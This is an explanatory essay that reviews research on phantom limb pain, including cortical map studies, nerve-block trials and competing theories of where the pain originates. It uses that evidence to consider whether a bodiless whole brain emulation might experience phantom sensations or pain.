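# Phantom Limb Pain and Loss of Bodily Input as Models for a Brain Emulation Without a Body

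## What is a phantom limb, and what is a brain emulation?

A phantom limb is an arm or leg that a person continues to feel after losing it. Most people who have an amputation feel one for at least some time, and for many of them it hurts. The brain continues to produce the experience of a limb that no longer sends it ordinary signals. A brain emulation, which is a computer model of a human brain, would receive no such signals from any body part if it were run without a body.

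Aternali, Lumsden-Ruegg and colleagues (2024), in *Reduction in post-amputation phantom limb pain intensity*, describe a man of 35 who had lost his right leg above the knee in a road collision. Soon after the amputation, he felt the missing foot level with the intact one. It hurt every day for more than a year. It felt "encased in cement" and pressed from all sides, and the pain got worse as the day went on. He rated it 10 on a scale where 10 is the worst imaginable. About a year after the amputation, when he began to use a prosthesis, the phantom foot started to move up towards the stump and the pain eased. Four years on, he felt a full-sized foot at the level of his upper thigh, partly inside the stump. Most of the time he felt a light pressure on it, as if it were under water, which he rated 1 and which did not interfere with his day. After exercise, it felt like an open blister being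 rubbed. About once a month, he had shocks every 30 to 60 seconds for about 24 hours, which he rated 9 or 10, and he did not sleep.

A phantom sensation is any feeling, painful or not, in a body part that is missing or no longer sends signals. According to Schone, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Making sense of phantom limb pain*, about 80% of amputees have painless phantom sensations, in which they feel the limb's movement, size or position, or feel things like touch and warmth on its skin. Phantom limb pain is pain in the missing part of the limb, and residual limb pain is pain in the stump. The two can have different causes. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-term outcomes of spinal cord stimulation for refractory phantom limb pain* that stump pain may have a local mechanical source or may come from a neuroma, a tangle of regrowing fibres at the end of a cut nerve. They class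 phantom limb pain as neuropathic, meaning that it results from damage or disease in the part of the nervous system that carries bodily feeling. In practice, the two kinds of pain can be hard to tell apart. The man with the phantom foot said in his interview that he had had no significant stump pain since the leg healed, but a month earlier, on a questionnaire app, he had rated his stump pain and his phantom pain both at 5 out of 10 for the past week.

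Phantom pain can also occur in body parts other than limbs. *Pain without presence* (Wu, Saini and colleagues, 2025) lists cases after the loss of an eye, a breast or a tooth, and traces the first description of phantom pain to the French barber-surgeon Ambroise Paré in 1551. Phantom pain can also follow deafferentation of a part that is still attached, such as an arm. Deafferentation is the loss of afferent signals, the nerve signals that travel from the body towards the spinal cord and brain.

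### From the fingertip to the cortex

When the edge of a coin presses on the tip of the index finger, it deforms receptors in the skin. These set off a train of electrical impulses in a thick, insulated nerve fibre, which carries them up the arm at tens of metres per second. In the neck, just outside the spinal cord, the impulses pass a dorsal root ganglion, a cluster of sensory nerve cell bodies. Each cell has a single fibre that splits in two. One branch runs to the skin and the other enters the spinal cord, so a single cell stretches from the fingertip to the base of the brain.

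The touch fibre climbs the cord on its own side and ends in the cuneate nucleus, a relay in the brainstem. There a second cell picks up the signal and carries it across to the opposite side and up to the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. A third cell connects the thalamus to the primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain's surface where neighbouring patches mostly serve neighbouring parts of the body. Researchers disagree about how far this layout, called the body map, outlasts the limb. Pain signals take a different route. According to Wu and colleagues, pain fibres first connect to other cells in the dorsal horn, at the back of the cord, and other signals can strengthen or weaken the pain signals as they travel up through the brainstem to the thalamus.

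Impulses from a finger and a toe are the same kind of signal. Where a person feels an impulse depends on which nerve pathway is active, and activity that starts partway along the pathway can feel as though it started in the skin. Wu and colleagues cite studies in which microstimulation of the thalamus evoked both phantom sensations and phantom pain without any stimulus to the body.

Injuries break this line at different points. Amputation removes the receptors and cuts the line between the skin and the ganglion. The ganglion cells usually survive with their connection to the cord, and their cut fibres can fire spontaneously. Root avulsion tears the nerve roots out of the cord, typically in a motorcycle crash that wrenches the arm away from the neck. The arm remains and its ganglion cells often survive, but their signals can't enter the cord. A complete spinal cord injury interrupts the fibres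 running up to the brain at the level of the damage. Below that level, the skin, nerves and cord may all still work well enough for reflexes, but the brain receives no signals from them through the cord. A stroke can take away feeling even when the whole line from the body is intact, because it destroys tissue the brain needs to receive the signals, in the thalamus, in the cortex or in the fibres between them.

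### How many amputees have phantom pain

The usual figure for the prevalence of phantom limb pain after amputation is 64%. Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues (2020) reached it in *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain* by pooling 39 data sets with 12,738 people, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 68%. That interval understates the uncertainty, because results from single studies ranged from under 30% to 85.6%. The I² statistic, which estimates how much of the variation between studies goes beyond sampling chance, was 96%. When the reviewers kept only the four data sets with a low risk of bias, I² fell to 45% and the estimate barely changed, to 63%. An estimate of about six in ten therefore holds up reasonably well, though it is less clear which population it describes.

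Part of the trouble is time. Whether someone has phantom pain now, has had it in the past month or has ever had it are separate questions, and Schone and colleagues complain that researchers are often not specific about which one they asked. Stankevicius, Wallwork and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence and incidence of phantom limb pain, phantom limb sensations and telescoping*, kept the questions apart in a review of 15 studies, which they judged too different from one another to pool:

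| Time window | Phantom limb pain | Phantom limb sensations |
|---|---|---|
| At the moment of asking | 6.7%–88.1% | 32.4%–90% |
| Past one to three months | 49%–93.5% | 56.9%–65% |
| Ever since the amputation | 76%–87% | 87% |

The 64% figure and the range of 6.7% to 88.1% come from different reviews, and the range covers only pain that people had when they were asked. Papers sometimes cite the two together, as Ma and colleagues do, so a reader could easily mistake the range for the spread around the 64%.

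The method of counting matters at least as much. Two recent studies covered leg amputations, almost all of them due to disease. For *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain* (2024), Limakatso, Ndhlovu and colleagues telephoned 208 people in South Africa, some of whom had lost both legs, and found phantom pain in the previous week in 72% of the amputated limbs. *Incidence of Clinically Documented Phantom Limb Pain During Hospitalization* (2026), a study of hospital records in Japan, reports it in 10.4% of 298 patients. The Japanese figure includes only pain that a surgeon or anaesthetist diagnosed and recorded during the hospital stay, typically the first month or two, and it excludes pain from neuromas. The South Africans had lost their legs ten months earlier on average, and an interviewer asked them directly about their pain. Some of the sevenfold gap may be real, but unrecorded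 pain probably accounts for much of it.

Loose definitions have the opposite effect. Only 12 of the studies in the 2020 review defined phantom limb pain clearly. Others used a broader description, such as pain in the limb after amputation, which includes stump pain, and Limakatso and colleagues suspect that this inflated their estimate. They also found a lower rate in developing countries, 54% compared with 67% in developed countries, and could not say why. Only seven of the data sets came from developing countries. Recruitment through clinics may also have distorted both figures, since people in pain are more likely to stay in care where it is available. The reviewers counted China, the source of one of the lowest results, as a developed country, which if anything makes the gap look smaller. The cause of the amputation may matter too, but studying a more uniform group does not make the estimate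 much more precise. *A systematic review of the prevalence of postamputation and chronic neuropathic pain* covers only combat injuries and gives 57%, with an interval from 46% to 68%.

A yes-or-no count of phantom pain also leaves out how severe the pain is. In one survey that Schone and colleagues reproduce, 42% of amputees reported no phantom pain, 9% mild, 32% moderate and 17% severe pain. The South Africans who had pain averaged only 2.2 out of 10 on a combined severity score, with about four episodes a week. Even a very large loss can leave a phantom without pain. *The lived complexity of phantom limb telescoping* (Aternali, Lumsden-Ruegg and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 amputees whose phantoms had shortened. One had lost parts of all four limbs to sepsis seven months before. He felt phantoms of both arms and had no phantom pain in either. Losing the input from a limb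 therefore doesn't by itself determine whether the phantom will hurt, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring that a computer model of a brain would be in pain because it has no body.

### Emulation and simulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) describes a brain emulation as a software model built from a detailed scan of a particular brain's structure, and faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original when run on suitable hardware. In their terms, a simulation mimics only outward results, while an emulation also mimics the internal chain of causes that produces them, at some chosen level of detail.

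Sandberg and Bostrom define simulation and emulation formally. The original system has a state x(t) that changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t), rule F and output function G. The model simulates the original if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the original if F is also the same as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This second condition rules out a model that gives the correct outputs only because G was cleverly chosen. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that a real brain probably contains chaotic dynamics, so no model could track it exactly for long. They suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise.

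*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, using the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

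A language model trained on the diary of the man with the phantom foot could write convincingly about cement and electric shocks, but its sentences would not be evidence of pain, because they would come from patterns in his text. An emulation of his brain would produce the same sentences only if the modelled versions of the cells that made him say them were active. Findings about patients' nerves and brains can therefore bear on an emulation, though they have little to do with a system that only talks like a patient.

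Whether the emulation would feel what it reports is a separate question. Sandberg and Bostrom reserve the term "mind emulation" for a brain emulation detailed and correct enough to produce the phenomenological effects of a mind, and they leave consciousness out of their technical analysis. They assume that accurate behaviour requires a model of the brain and some parts of the body, though not the whole body. The simulated body would receive the emulation's motor commands and return sensory signals, and they set two standards for it. An "adequate" body supplies enough information of the right kind for the emulation to function and act, while a "convincing" one feels nearly or wholly like the original. They think early emulations would need only an adequate body, so they do not expect the body to be a major bottleneck. This judgment is about getting an emulation to work, and it leaves open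 what living with a merely adequate body would be like.

No human brain emulation exists. Zanichelli and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses was about one cubic millimetre, less than 0.0001% of the whole brain. Researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. Simulations approaching the scale of a human brain have run on large computer clusters, but these were feasibility tests with simplified neurons. The most advanced models with bodies are of small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans*. Any statement about what a human emulation would feel is therefore an inference, and the most relevant evidence comes from people who have lost part of their bodily input.

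The central question is whether missing bodily input would make an emulated brain feel what these patients feel, if it can feel anything. An amputee has lost the signals from one limb but still has living, damaged nerves attached to his spinal cord. An emulation without a body could lack signals from the whole body, and it would have no damaged nerves unless its builders modelled them. If phantom pain starts in the cut nerves, an emulation might not have it, but if the brain can generate the pain by itself, a faithful copy of the brain could too.

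## Does the brain keep its map of a lost limb?

The best-known account of how the brain itself could cause phantom pain is that inputs from other body parts take over the missing limb's area in the brain's map of the body, but newer brain scans have cast doubt on whether this happens at all. When a hand stops sending signals, the inputs would come from the face and upper arm, whose areas lie on either side of the hand's area in the primary somatosensory cortex. The brain would then mistake the resulting activity for pain in the hand. If this were right, losing input would be enough to cause phantom pain, and an emulation without a body would be at risk of it.

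### The evidence for a takeover

The idea that the brain's map changes after the loss of a limb came from experiments on monkeys. When researchers amputated a monkey's finger, the cortex that had served it began to respond to the fingers on either side. These changes covered only 1 to 2 mm, and researchers took that as the limit, because the endings of a single fibre from the thalamus spread over about the same distance. *Massive cortical reorganization after sensory deafferentation in adult macaques* (Pons et al., 1991) reported changes about ten times as large. Twelve years before that study, surgeons had cut the sensory roots of one arm next to the monkeys' spinal cords, which left the arm attached but without feeling. The cortex that had served the arm now responded to touch on the lower face, over a stretch of 10 to 14 mm.

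To find out what such a change feels like, Ramachandran, Rogers-Ramachandran and Stewart (1992), in *Perceptual correlates of massive cortical reorganization*, touched the skin of two people who had lost an arm and one who had lost a finger. Touches on the face produced feelings in the phantom hand, and particular points on the face matched particular fingers. When a drop of warm water ran down the face, the patient also felt it running down the phantom hand. One patient had these feelings only four weeks after the amputation. Ramachandran and colleagues suggested that phantoms might exist partly because stray signals from the face and upper arm reach the hand's cortex. In *Hand-to-Face Remapping But No Differences in Temporal Discrimination Observed* (2017), brushing the face with a cotton bud evoked phantom sensations in only 42.1% of arm amputees.

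In *Phantom-limb pain as a perceptual correlate of cortical reorganization following arm amputation*, Flor, Elbert and colleagues (1995) connected the takeover to pain. They interviewed 65 arm amputees by telephone and chose 13 who differed widely in how much phantom pain they had. A device pressed lightly on both sides of each person's lip or chin, and on the thumb and little finger of the remaining hand, 1,000 times at each place. Sensors near the head measured the magnetic fields that the brain produced in response, and the researchers used these to calculate one central location for each response. They couldn't touch the missing hand, so they assumed that its area in the brain mirrored the intact hand's area in the other half. They measured reorganisation by how far the face response had shifted towards the hand area on the amputated side, compared with the intact side.

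The shift averaged 2.05 cm in the eight people with phantom pain and 0.43 cm in the five without. Across all 13, the size of the shift had a correlation of 0.93 with the intensity of the pain, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The shift had no significant relationship with painless phantom sensations or stump pain. It was also unrelated to whether touching the face produced feelings in the phantom, which happened in four people. These results supported a link between the shift and pain, but not the idea that a takeover explains phantoms in general. Flor and colleagues suggested that the change in the cortex might cause the pain. A correlation can't establish that, and choosing people for their wide range of pain tends to make a correlation larger.

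### The missing hand's own activity

In 2013, a group led by the neuroscientist Tamar Makin measured activity in the brain area for the missing hand. If the face takes over more of this area in people with more pain, those people should have the least hand activity left. The group used functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity, to scan 18 people who had lost an arm an average of 18 years earlier. Sixteen had phantom hands vivid enough to move voluntarily. When they did so, the hand area was about as active as in 22 two-handed people moving a real hand.

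People with worse chronic phantom pain had more activity (a correlation of 0.67), the opposite of what the takeover theory predicts. Lip movements produced no more activity in the hand area of amputees than in that of the comparison group, and this activity was not significantly related to pain. Amputees had less grey matter in the hand area than people with two hands, but amputees with more pain had more grey matter there than those with less pain. The researchers concluded that the hand area deteriorates when it loses input, and that continuing pain helps to maintain it, whether the pain begins in injured nerves or elsewhere in the brain.

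These two studies of similar patients reached opposite conclusions partly because they measured different things. Flor's team touched the face and located the centre of the response, while Makin's team asked people to move the phantom and measured how strongly the hand area responded. Both results could hold in the same brain, since a patch of cortex could respond a little more to the face than before and still respond strongly to attempts to move the hand. The teams also scored pain differently. Flor's team used a standard scale of pain intensity, while Makin's divided the worst pain by a frequency code from 1 for constant pain to 5 for pain once a month or less. A pain of 8 out of 10 would count as 4 if it came daily and 1.6 if it came monthly. Flor's team proposed that the changed map produced the pain, and Makin's that the pain preserved the map, but neither team's data could test the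 direction of cause.

Later studies did not settle the matter. Kikkert, Johansen-Berg and colleagues (2018), from Makin's group, again found a link between pain and phantom-hand activity, in *Reaffirming the link between chronic phantom limb pain and maintained missing hand*. So did *Neural basis of induced phantom limb pain relief* (2019), with a correlation of 0.55 in a small sample. The evidence linking pain to remapping of the face is more mixed. In their joint review, *Brain (re)organisation following amputation*, Makin and Flor (2020) accept that several studies have repeated the 1995 finding with other methods and patients. But Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, found that phantom pain was independent of remapping. All these comparisons were also weakened because nobody had scanned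 the patients before they lost the arm.

### Scans before and after amputation

Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), with Makin as senior author, made that comparison in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*. Over seven years, they recruited 18 people who were preparing to lose a hand. They scanned six of them before surgery, and three completed the study. Of these three, one had a malformation of the blood vessels in the upper arm, one had a slowly growing tumour, and one had a syndrome that had caused several chronic fractures in the arm. Before surgery, all three could still move every finger, though the person with the tumour had limited control.

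The team scanned each patient twice before the amputation and again three and six months after it. They also scanned the first patient at a year and a half and the second at five years. To measure how much a map varies between sessions without an amputation, they scanned sixteen people with both arms four times over a similar six-month schedule. In the scanner, everyone tapped one finger at a time, pursed their lips and curled their toes. After the amputation, the three patients tried to tap their phantom fingers. Muscles in the stump contracted, and attempting a movement activated the cortex differently from imagining it, so these were real attempts to move.

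To find out whether the hand's area had moved, the team divided the touch cortex into 49 numbered strips, running between the lip end and the foot end, and calculated a centre of gravity:

COG = Σ(i × βᵢ) / Σβᵢ

Here i is the number of a strip and βᵢ is the average activity in it. If activity spread from the hand towards the lips, the centre would move that way. In all three patients, the centres for the whole hand and for each finger moved no more over six months than in the comparison group. The fine pattern of activity for each finger was also similar before and after surgery, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.91 at six months.

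The team then trained a computer program to distinguish pairs of fingers using scans taken before amputation and tested it on scans of the phantom fingers, and vice versa. At each person's last scan, accuracy was about 90% for the first and third patients and 67% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing. The second patient's fingers had been harder to tell apart even before the operation. The lip map did not spread into the hand area in any of the three. Maps from 26 other people, who had lost an arm 23.5 years earlier on average, looked much the same, so there was no sign that the lip map spreads slowly over decades.

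Schone and colleagues conclude that signals from within the brain, such as commands to move, can maintain the hand's map without any input from the hand. This fits an earlier study, *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016), which used a more powerful scanner and found separate areas for the missing fingers decades after amputation.

### What the scans could have missed

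The study had only three patients, and comparing one person with 16 others can detect only large differences. There may have been small losses. The second and third patients' fingers were somewhat harder to tell apart at the last scan than at the start, although the long gap between scans may explain that. In two of the three patients, the missing hand's fingers were also less distinct than the intact hand's, by more than the usual difference between two hands. A takeover on the scale that Flor's team reported would be much larger. The scanner divided the brain into cubes 2 mm wide, so a shift of 2 cm would cross about ten of them.

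The scans could easily have missed smaller changes. Each cube contains many neurons, and the analysis blurred the signal over a further 3 mm. The team also located the touch cortex with a standard atlas, so some of the signal may have come from neighbouring areas. Scans like these can't show whether individual cells have formed new connections or begun to respond weakly to the face.

The choice of task is a more serious limitation. The monkey researchers touched the skin, whereas the patients moved or tried to move. In Askham's *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (2025), a news report on the study, the neuroscientist Ben Godde objects that motor commands drive a map made this way, so a map made by touch could still have changed. Makin replies that pursing the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, and that the lip map stayed in place. Her reply is fairly convincing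 for the lips, though light touch might reveal weak inputs that movement hides. It doesn't apply to the hand, because a missing hand has no touch receptors to stimulate. The scans show that attempts to move the hand can still activate its map, but not which signals from the body now reach the same cortex.

Godde also suggests that the brain may already have lost some input from the patients' diseased arms, so reorganisation could have happened before the first scan. Hand activity in all three patients was normal at that scan, which makes a large earlier change unlikely but does not rule out a subtle one.

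### What counts as reorganisation

Part of the dispute is about what "reorganisation" means. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reserve the word for cases where an area receives a new input, performs a new computation on it, and the result matters for behaviour. They argue that the monkey experiments don't meet this standard, partly because of how researchers drew the maps. The usual method, called winner-takes-all, assigns each patch of cortex to whichever body part activates it most. If a patch responds to the hand with a strength of 10 and to the lips with a strength of 2, the map labels it "hand". After an amputation nobody can touch the hand, so the map labels the patch "lips", even though its response to the lips is still 2.

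Godde accepts that losing input can unmask existing connections, but he counts the change in how neurons respond as a form of reorganisation. On this point, he and Makin could agree about what the neurons do and still disagree about whether to call it reorganisation.

However, neither a change of label nor the 2025 scans can account for the evidence from monkeys. *The reactivation of somatosensory cortex and behavioral recovery after sensory loss* (Qi, Kaas and Reed, 2014) reports that completely cutting the touch pathway from the hand, high in the spinal cord, silences the hand's cortex. *Altered expression of reorganized inputs as they ascend* reports that responses to the face appear there six months or more after such an injury. If the cortex had responded to the face all along, it should not have fallen silent or taken months to respond. *Growth of new brainstem connections in adult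 monkeys with massive sensory loss* (Jain, Florence and colleagues, 2000) offers a possible explanation, that nerve fibres grow new connections in the brainstem, below the cortex. Existing connections might also strengthen slowly, as Makin and Krakauer would expect.

The type of injury may explain much of the difference. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The “body map” integrated into the brain does not change* (2025), the neurophysiologist Juan de los Reyes Aguilar argues that reorganisation is less likely after an amputation than after a spinal cord injury, because an amputation leaves the sensory nerve cells able to send signals to the cortex. As support, he notes that surgeons had attached the cut nerves to other muscles, but they did so for only one of the three patients, and the maps of the other two were just as stable. His broader point still holds, because the monkeys that Pons and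 colleagues studied had lost the connection to the spinal cord that amputees normally keep.

### A stable map with and without pain

The three patients had similarly stable maps but very different pain. According to the University of Cambridge, the patient whose nerves surgeons had attached to new tissue had substantial limb pain before the operation and now has none, while the other two still have phantom pain. Since those two had no measurable spread of the lip map, phantom pain doesn't require a large spread, at least not one visible when people move their lips. This also weakens the rationale for therapies designed to reverse such a spread. A smaller change in the map, or changes in other parts of the brain, could still contribute to pain.

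A preserved map does not explain the pain either, since the first patient has the map and no pain. It may help explain why people feel pain in a particular missing finger instead of in the stump, because the map still has an area for that finger that activity can reach. The scans can't show where that activity starts, which nerve-block experiments test more directly. De los Reyes Aguilar notes that in the two patients who still had pain, it changed from burning to cold pricks and itching, which could reflect a change either in the nerves or in how excitable the cortex is.

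A faithful emulation of an adult's brain would include the hand's map. If the emulation tried to move a missing hand, the command could activate that map as it does in an amputee, and if the emulation could feel anything, it might well feel a hand. It is less certain that the map would last, because an emulation with no input at all would be more like the monkeys with cut nerve roots than like the three patients.

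## Does phantom limb pain start in the cut nerves or in the brain?

Ongoing phantom limb pain usually depends on signals from the cut nerves. In most amputees tested, anaesthetic around those nerves reduced or stopped the pain within minutes. This doesn't show where the pain starts, because the spinal cord or brain could generate it but need nerve signals to sustain it. In some patients, the pain continues even while the nerves are anaesthetised.

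### How a cut nerve could cause pain

When the cut fibres regrow after an amputation, they have no nerve to follow, so they often tangle into a neuroma. In the first few weeks, most of the fibres hardly regrow and end in smooth swellings called end bulbs. Wu and colleagues note that neuromas are most excitable in this period, which suggests that the abnormal firing starts in the end bulbs and doesn't depend on the later tangle.

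A nerve fibre fires when sodium ions flow into it through channels in its membrane. After an injury, these channels build up in the neuroma and the fibres fire more easily. Light pressure can trigger them, and some fire without any stimulus. When researchers cut the femoral nerve in rats, fine fibres in the neuroma fired spontaneously and in response to pressure, and the local anaesthetic lidocaine stopped the firing. Neuromas from people with neuropathic pain also contain more sodium channels than usual.

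The dorsal root ganglion is another possible source. *K+ Channels in Primary Afferents and Their Role in Nerve Injury-Induced Pain* cites recordings from animals showing that cutting a nerve makes the ganglion cells more excitable and can make them fire spontaneously. The increase in excitability was largest in animals that bit at the numb limb, a behavior researchers often take as a sign of pain.

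The brain attributes these impulses to the missing limb because they arrive along its old pathway. *Responsiveness of the somatosensory system after nerve injury and amputation* describes an experiment in which researchers stimulated bundles of nerve fibres in the stumps of six people who had lost a finger or a hand. More than three-quarters of the bundles produced a sensation in a phantom finger when stimulated.

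The evidence for some of these steps is indirect. Satala, Onofrei (Popa) and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Amputation to Persistent Pain* that most knowledge of the sodium channels comes from animals and from people with other nerve injuries, and that there is little direct evidence from amputees with phantom pain. They also associate neuromas more with stump pain than with phantom pain.

*Microelectrode recordings from transected nerves in amputees with phantom limb pain* (Nyström and Hagbarth, 1981) reports recordings from the nerves of two patients. The nerves that had served the phantom area were active without any stimulus. Tapping the neuromas made the phantom pain worse and set off extra impulses. Some of these impulses travelled at only 0.5 metres per second, a speed typical of thin pain fibres. Lidocaine in the neuromas stopped the impulses caused by tapping.

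Vaso, Adahan and colleagues (2014), in *Peripheral nervous system origin of phantom limb pain*, point out that it did not stop the ongoing activity. They think this activity probably came from the ganglia, since a ganglion cell can send impulses out along the nerve as well as into the cord. Two patients are too few to establish that. A stump nerve also carries outgoing signals to blood vessels and muscles, so some of the activity may not have been sensory.

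### What happens when anaesthetic blocks the nerves

If signals from the cut nerves cause the pain, blocking them should stop it. Birbaumer, Lutzenberger and colleagues (1997), in *Effects of Regional Anesthesia on Phantom Limb Pain Are Mirrored in Changes*, anaesthetised the brachial plexus, the network of nerves between the neck and the arm, in six people with phantom pain. The pain disappeared completely in three and persisted in the other three. In those who got relief, the shift in the brain's map that Flor and colleagues had linked to pain also disappeared within minutes, too quickly for newly grown connections to have caused it. The pain returned when the anaesthetic wore off a few hours later.

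The ganglia lie closer to the spinal cord than the plexus does, so this block would not have stopped signals that started in them. Vaso and colleagues therefore injected lidocaine nearer the cord in 31 leg amputees in Albania and Israel. Eleven had a spinal block, an injection into the fluid around the nerve roots in the lower back. Their pain had averaged 7.1 out of 10, and it stopped in all eleven, usually within 5 to 10 minutes. Painless phantom sensations also vanished in ten of them. The phantoms generally began to return after two or three hours, as the legs regained their strength.

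Eight of these people and five others then had an injection beside a single ganglion, where its nerve leaves the spine. The pain stopped in eleven of the thirteen and fell by an estimated 60% and 90% in the other two. One of the thirteen was a 57-year-old man who had lost his right foot to a land mine 11 years earlier. His phantom big toe felt painfully tight, but the other four toes didn't hurt and he could move them. The doctors first told him they were about to inject something but injected nothing. They then injected saline and contrast dye without telling him. He reported no change.

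When doctors secretly injected lidocaine beside one patient's L5 ganglion, he said within two minutes that most of the tightness had gone, and soon he could no longer feel his phantom big toe. He still felt the other toes until the doctors injected lidocaine beside the next ganglion up, about half an hour later. In another patient, who had lost both legs, an injection on the right stopped the pain only in the right phantom leg, and an injection on the left a week later stopped it only in the left. If the lidocaine had worked by spreading through the blood or up to the spinal cord, it should have affected both sides.

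To find out whether the signals came from the ganglia or from further down the nerve, the Israeli doctors used weaker lidocaine. According to Vaso and colleagues, stopping impulses from travelling along a fibre takes a concentration of about 100 millimolar, but about a ten-thousandth of that can stop a ganglion cell from starting them. A weak dose should therefore silence the ganglia and let impulses from the neuromas through. Fifteen people received injections of 0.3% lidocaine. The pain stopped in ten, fell by 75% to 95% in four and halved in one. Their stumps did not go numb, and they could walk on their prostheses moments later.

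Vaso and colleagues conclude that the ganglia are the main source of phantom pain. They had also tried lidocaine further down the leg in a few of the Albanian patients. Blocking a main nerve of the leg left the phantom unchanged in two people. In two, injecting lidocaine into the neuromas stopped the pain caused by tapping them but had little effect on the phantom.

The study has weaknesses. The staff knew what they were injecting, and no group received only placebo. The weak lidocaine was mixed with a steroid and contrast dye, and the fifteen people who received it had no separate saline injection for comparison. By the paper's own figures, a 0.3% solution is more than a thousand times stronger than needed to quiet ganglion cells, so it might have blocked some thin pain fibres without making the stump numb.

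The ganglion account doesn't predict the result of a larger trial. Ilfeld, Khatibi and colleagues (2021), in *Ambulatory continuous peripheral nerve blocks to treat postamputation phantom limb pain*, placed thin tubes beside the limb's nerves in 144 amputees, 121 of whom had lost a leg. They first injected 2% lidocaine through the tubes, and within 20 minutes the median phantom pain fell from 5 to 0, although at least a quarter of the patients still rated it 2 or more. In the leg amputees, the tubes were in the groin and in the buttock or behind the knee, well below the ganglia. If the ganglia were the main source, most of these patients should still have been in pain.

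Neuromas may matter more than Vaso and colleagues believe. The dose could also explain the fall in pain. Leg amputees received 800 mg of lidocaine in total, and enough of it may have reached the ganglia through the blood to reduce their activity. The patients had also received fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller, and there was no comparison group at this stage. These problems make the fall in pain weaker evidence about the nerves than its size suggests.

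In the randomised comparison that followed, 71 people received the anaesthetic ropivacaine through their tubes and 73 received saline, both for six days. Three weeks after the infusion ended, pain averaged 3.0 in the anaesthetic group and 4.5 in the saline group. After adjustment for baseline differences between the groups, the gap was 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.2). Some of the gap could reflect expectation, since 38% of the anaesthetic group guessed that they had received anaesthetic, compared with 14% of the saline group.

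From four weeks on, patients could switch to the other treatment, which makes later comparisons unreliable. Among those who didn't switch, pain had fallen by a median of 3.0 points with anaesthetic and 1.5 with saline at six months. At a year, it had fallen by 2.5 and 2.0 points.

### How the spinal cord or brain could cause pain

After a nerve injury, cells in the spinal cord can begin to respond too strongly to incoming signals, which is called central sensitisation. When thin pain fibres fire repeatedly, they release the chemical messenger glutamate, and the cord cells respond more strongly to each new impulse. This "wind-up" ends when the firing ends, but it can lead to longer-lasting sensitisation. The injury also weakens the cells that normally damp down pain signals, so even touch may begin to activate pain pathways.

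Central sensitisation could explain why weak signals from a cut nerve hurt so much, but whether it can cause pain by itself is doubtful. *Disrupted Biotensegrity in the Fiber Cellular Fascial Network and Neuroma Microenvironment* (Plaut, 2025) cites a 2022 review that found no convincing evidence that central sensitisation keeps causing pain after the original injury has healed. Plaut is defending a rival theory, that the pain comes from tension in the connective tissue around the neuroma.

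The psychologist Ronald Melzack argued that phantom limb pain starts in the brain. As Wu and colleagues summarise his theory, people inherit a network of brain connections, the neuromatrix, whose pattern of activity produces the feeling of having a body. The pattern includes emotion and thought as well as sensation. After an amputation, the network still produces the feeling of the limb, but its activity becomes abnormal without normal input, and the person feels this as pain. The theory predicts that a phantom can exist without any signals from the nerves and gives no reason to expect that silencing a cut nerve would remove one.

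In 2018, the prosthetics researcher Max Ortiz-Catalan proposed an explanation he called stochastic entanglement. The circuits that sensed and moved the limb are little used after an amputation, and their activity becomes more random. If they happen to fire at the same time as circuits involved in pain, the connections between the two can grow stronger, because brain cells that are active together tend to become linked. Later activity in the limb's circuits may then set off pain. Since the link forms by chance, only some amputees would develop pain. Using the limb's circuits for movement again should weaken the link.

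The accounts make different predictions about nerve blocks:

| Account | Anaesthetic in the neuroma or along the nerve | Anaesthetic at the ganglion or nerve roots |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromas fire | Pain stops | Pain stops |
| Ganglia fire | Pain continues | Pain stops |
| A sensitised cord amplifies nerve signals | Depends on where the signals start | Pain stops |
| The neuromatrix generates pain by itself | Pain continues | Pain continues |
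| Limb and pain circuits have become entangled | Pain continues, unless nerve signals drive the circuits | Pain continues, unless nerve signals drive the circuits |

### Does a successful block show where the pain starts?

If a nerve block stops the pain, the pain depended on nerve signals at that moment. But the same signals might not hurt if they reached a normal spinal cord and brain. The block would stop pain signals from a firing ganglion, but it would also stop harmless signals that a sensitised cord was turning into pain.

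The results from Vaso and colleagues count against the idea that the brain generates phantom pain entirely by itself, at least in the people they tested. One man had lost his leg 30 years earlier, and a spinal block still removed both his pain and his painless phantom sensations. If the pain had become fixed in the brain, it should have survived a few hours without input.

The brain also probably needs more than general background activity from the nerves. When the L5 ganglion stopped sending signals, the man injured by the land mine stopped feeling his phantom big toe but still felt the others. Losing a general signal would not remove the feeling of just one toe, so the signals probably carry information about particular parts of the foot.

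It is less clear why those signals hurt. Vaso and colleagues suggest that activity in pain fibres produces a painful phantom and activity in touch fibres a painless one. A sensitised spinal cord could also explain the difference, even if the same fibres fired in both cases. A block can't separate these explanations, but recordings of individual fibres in people with painful and painless phantoms could help.

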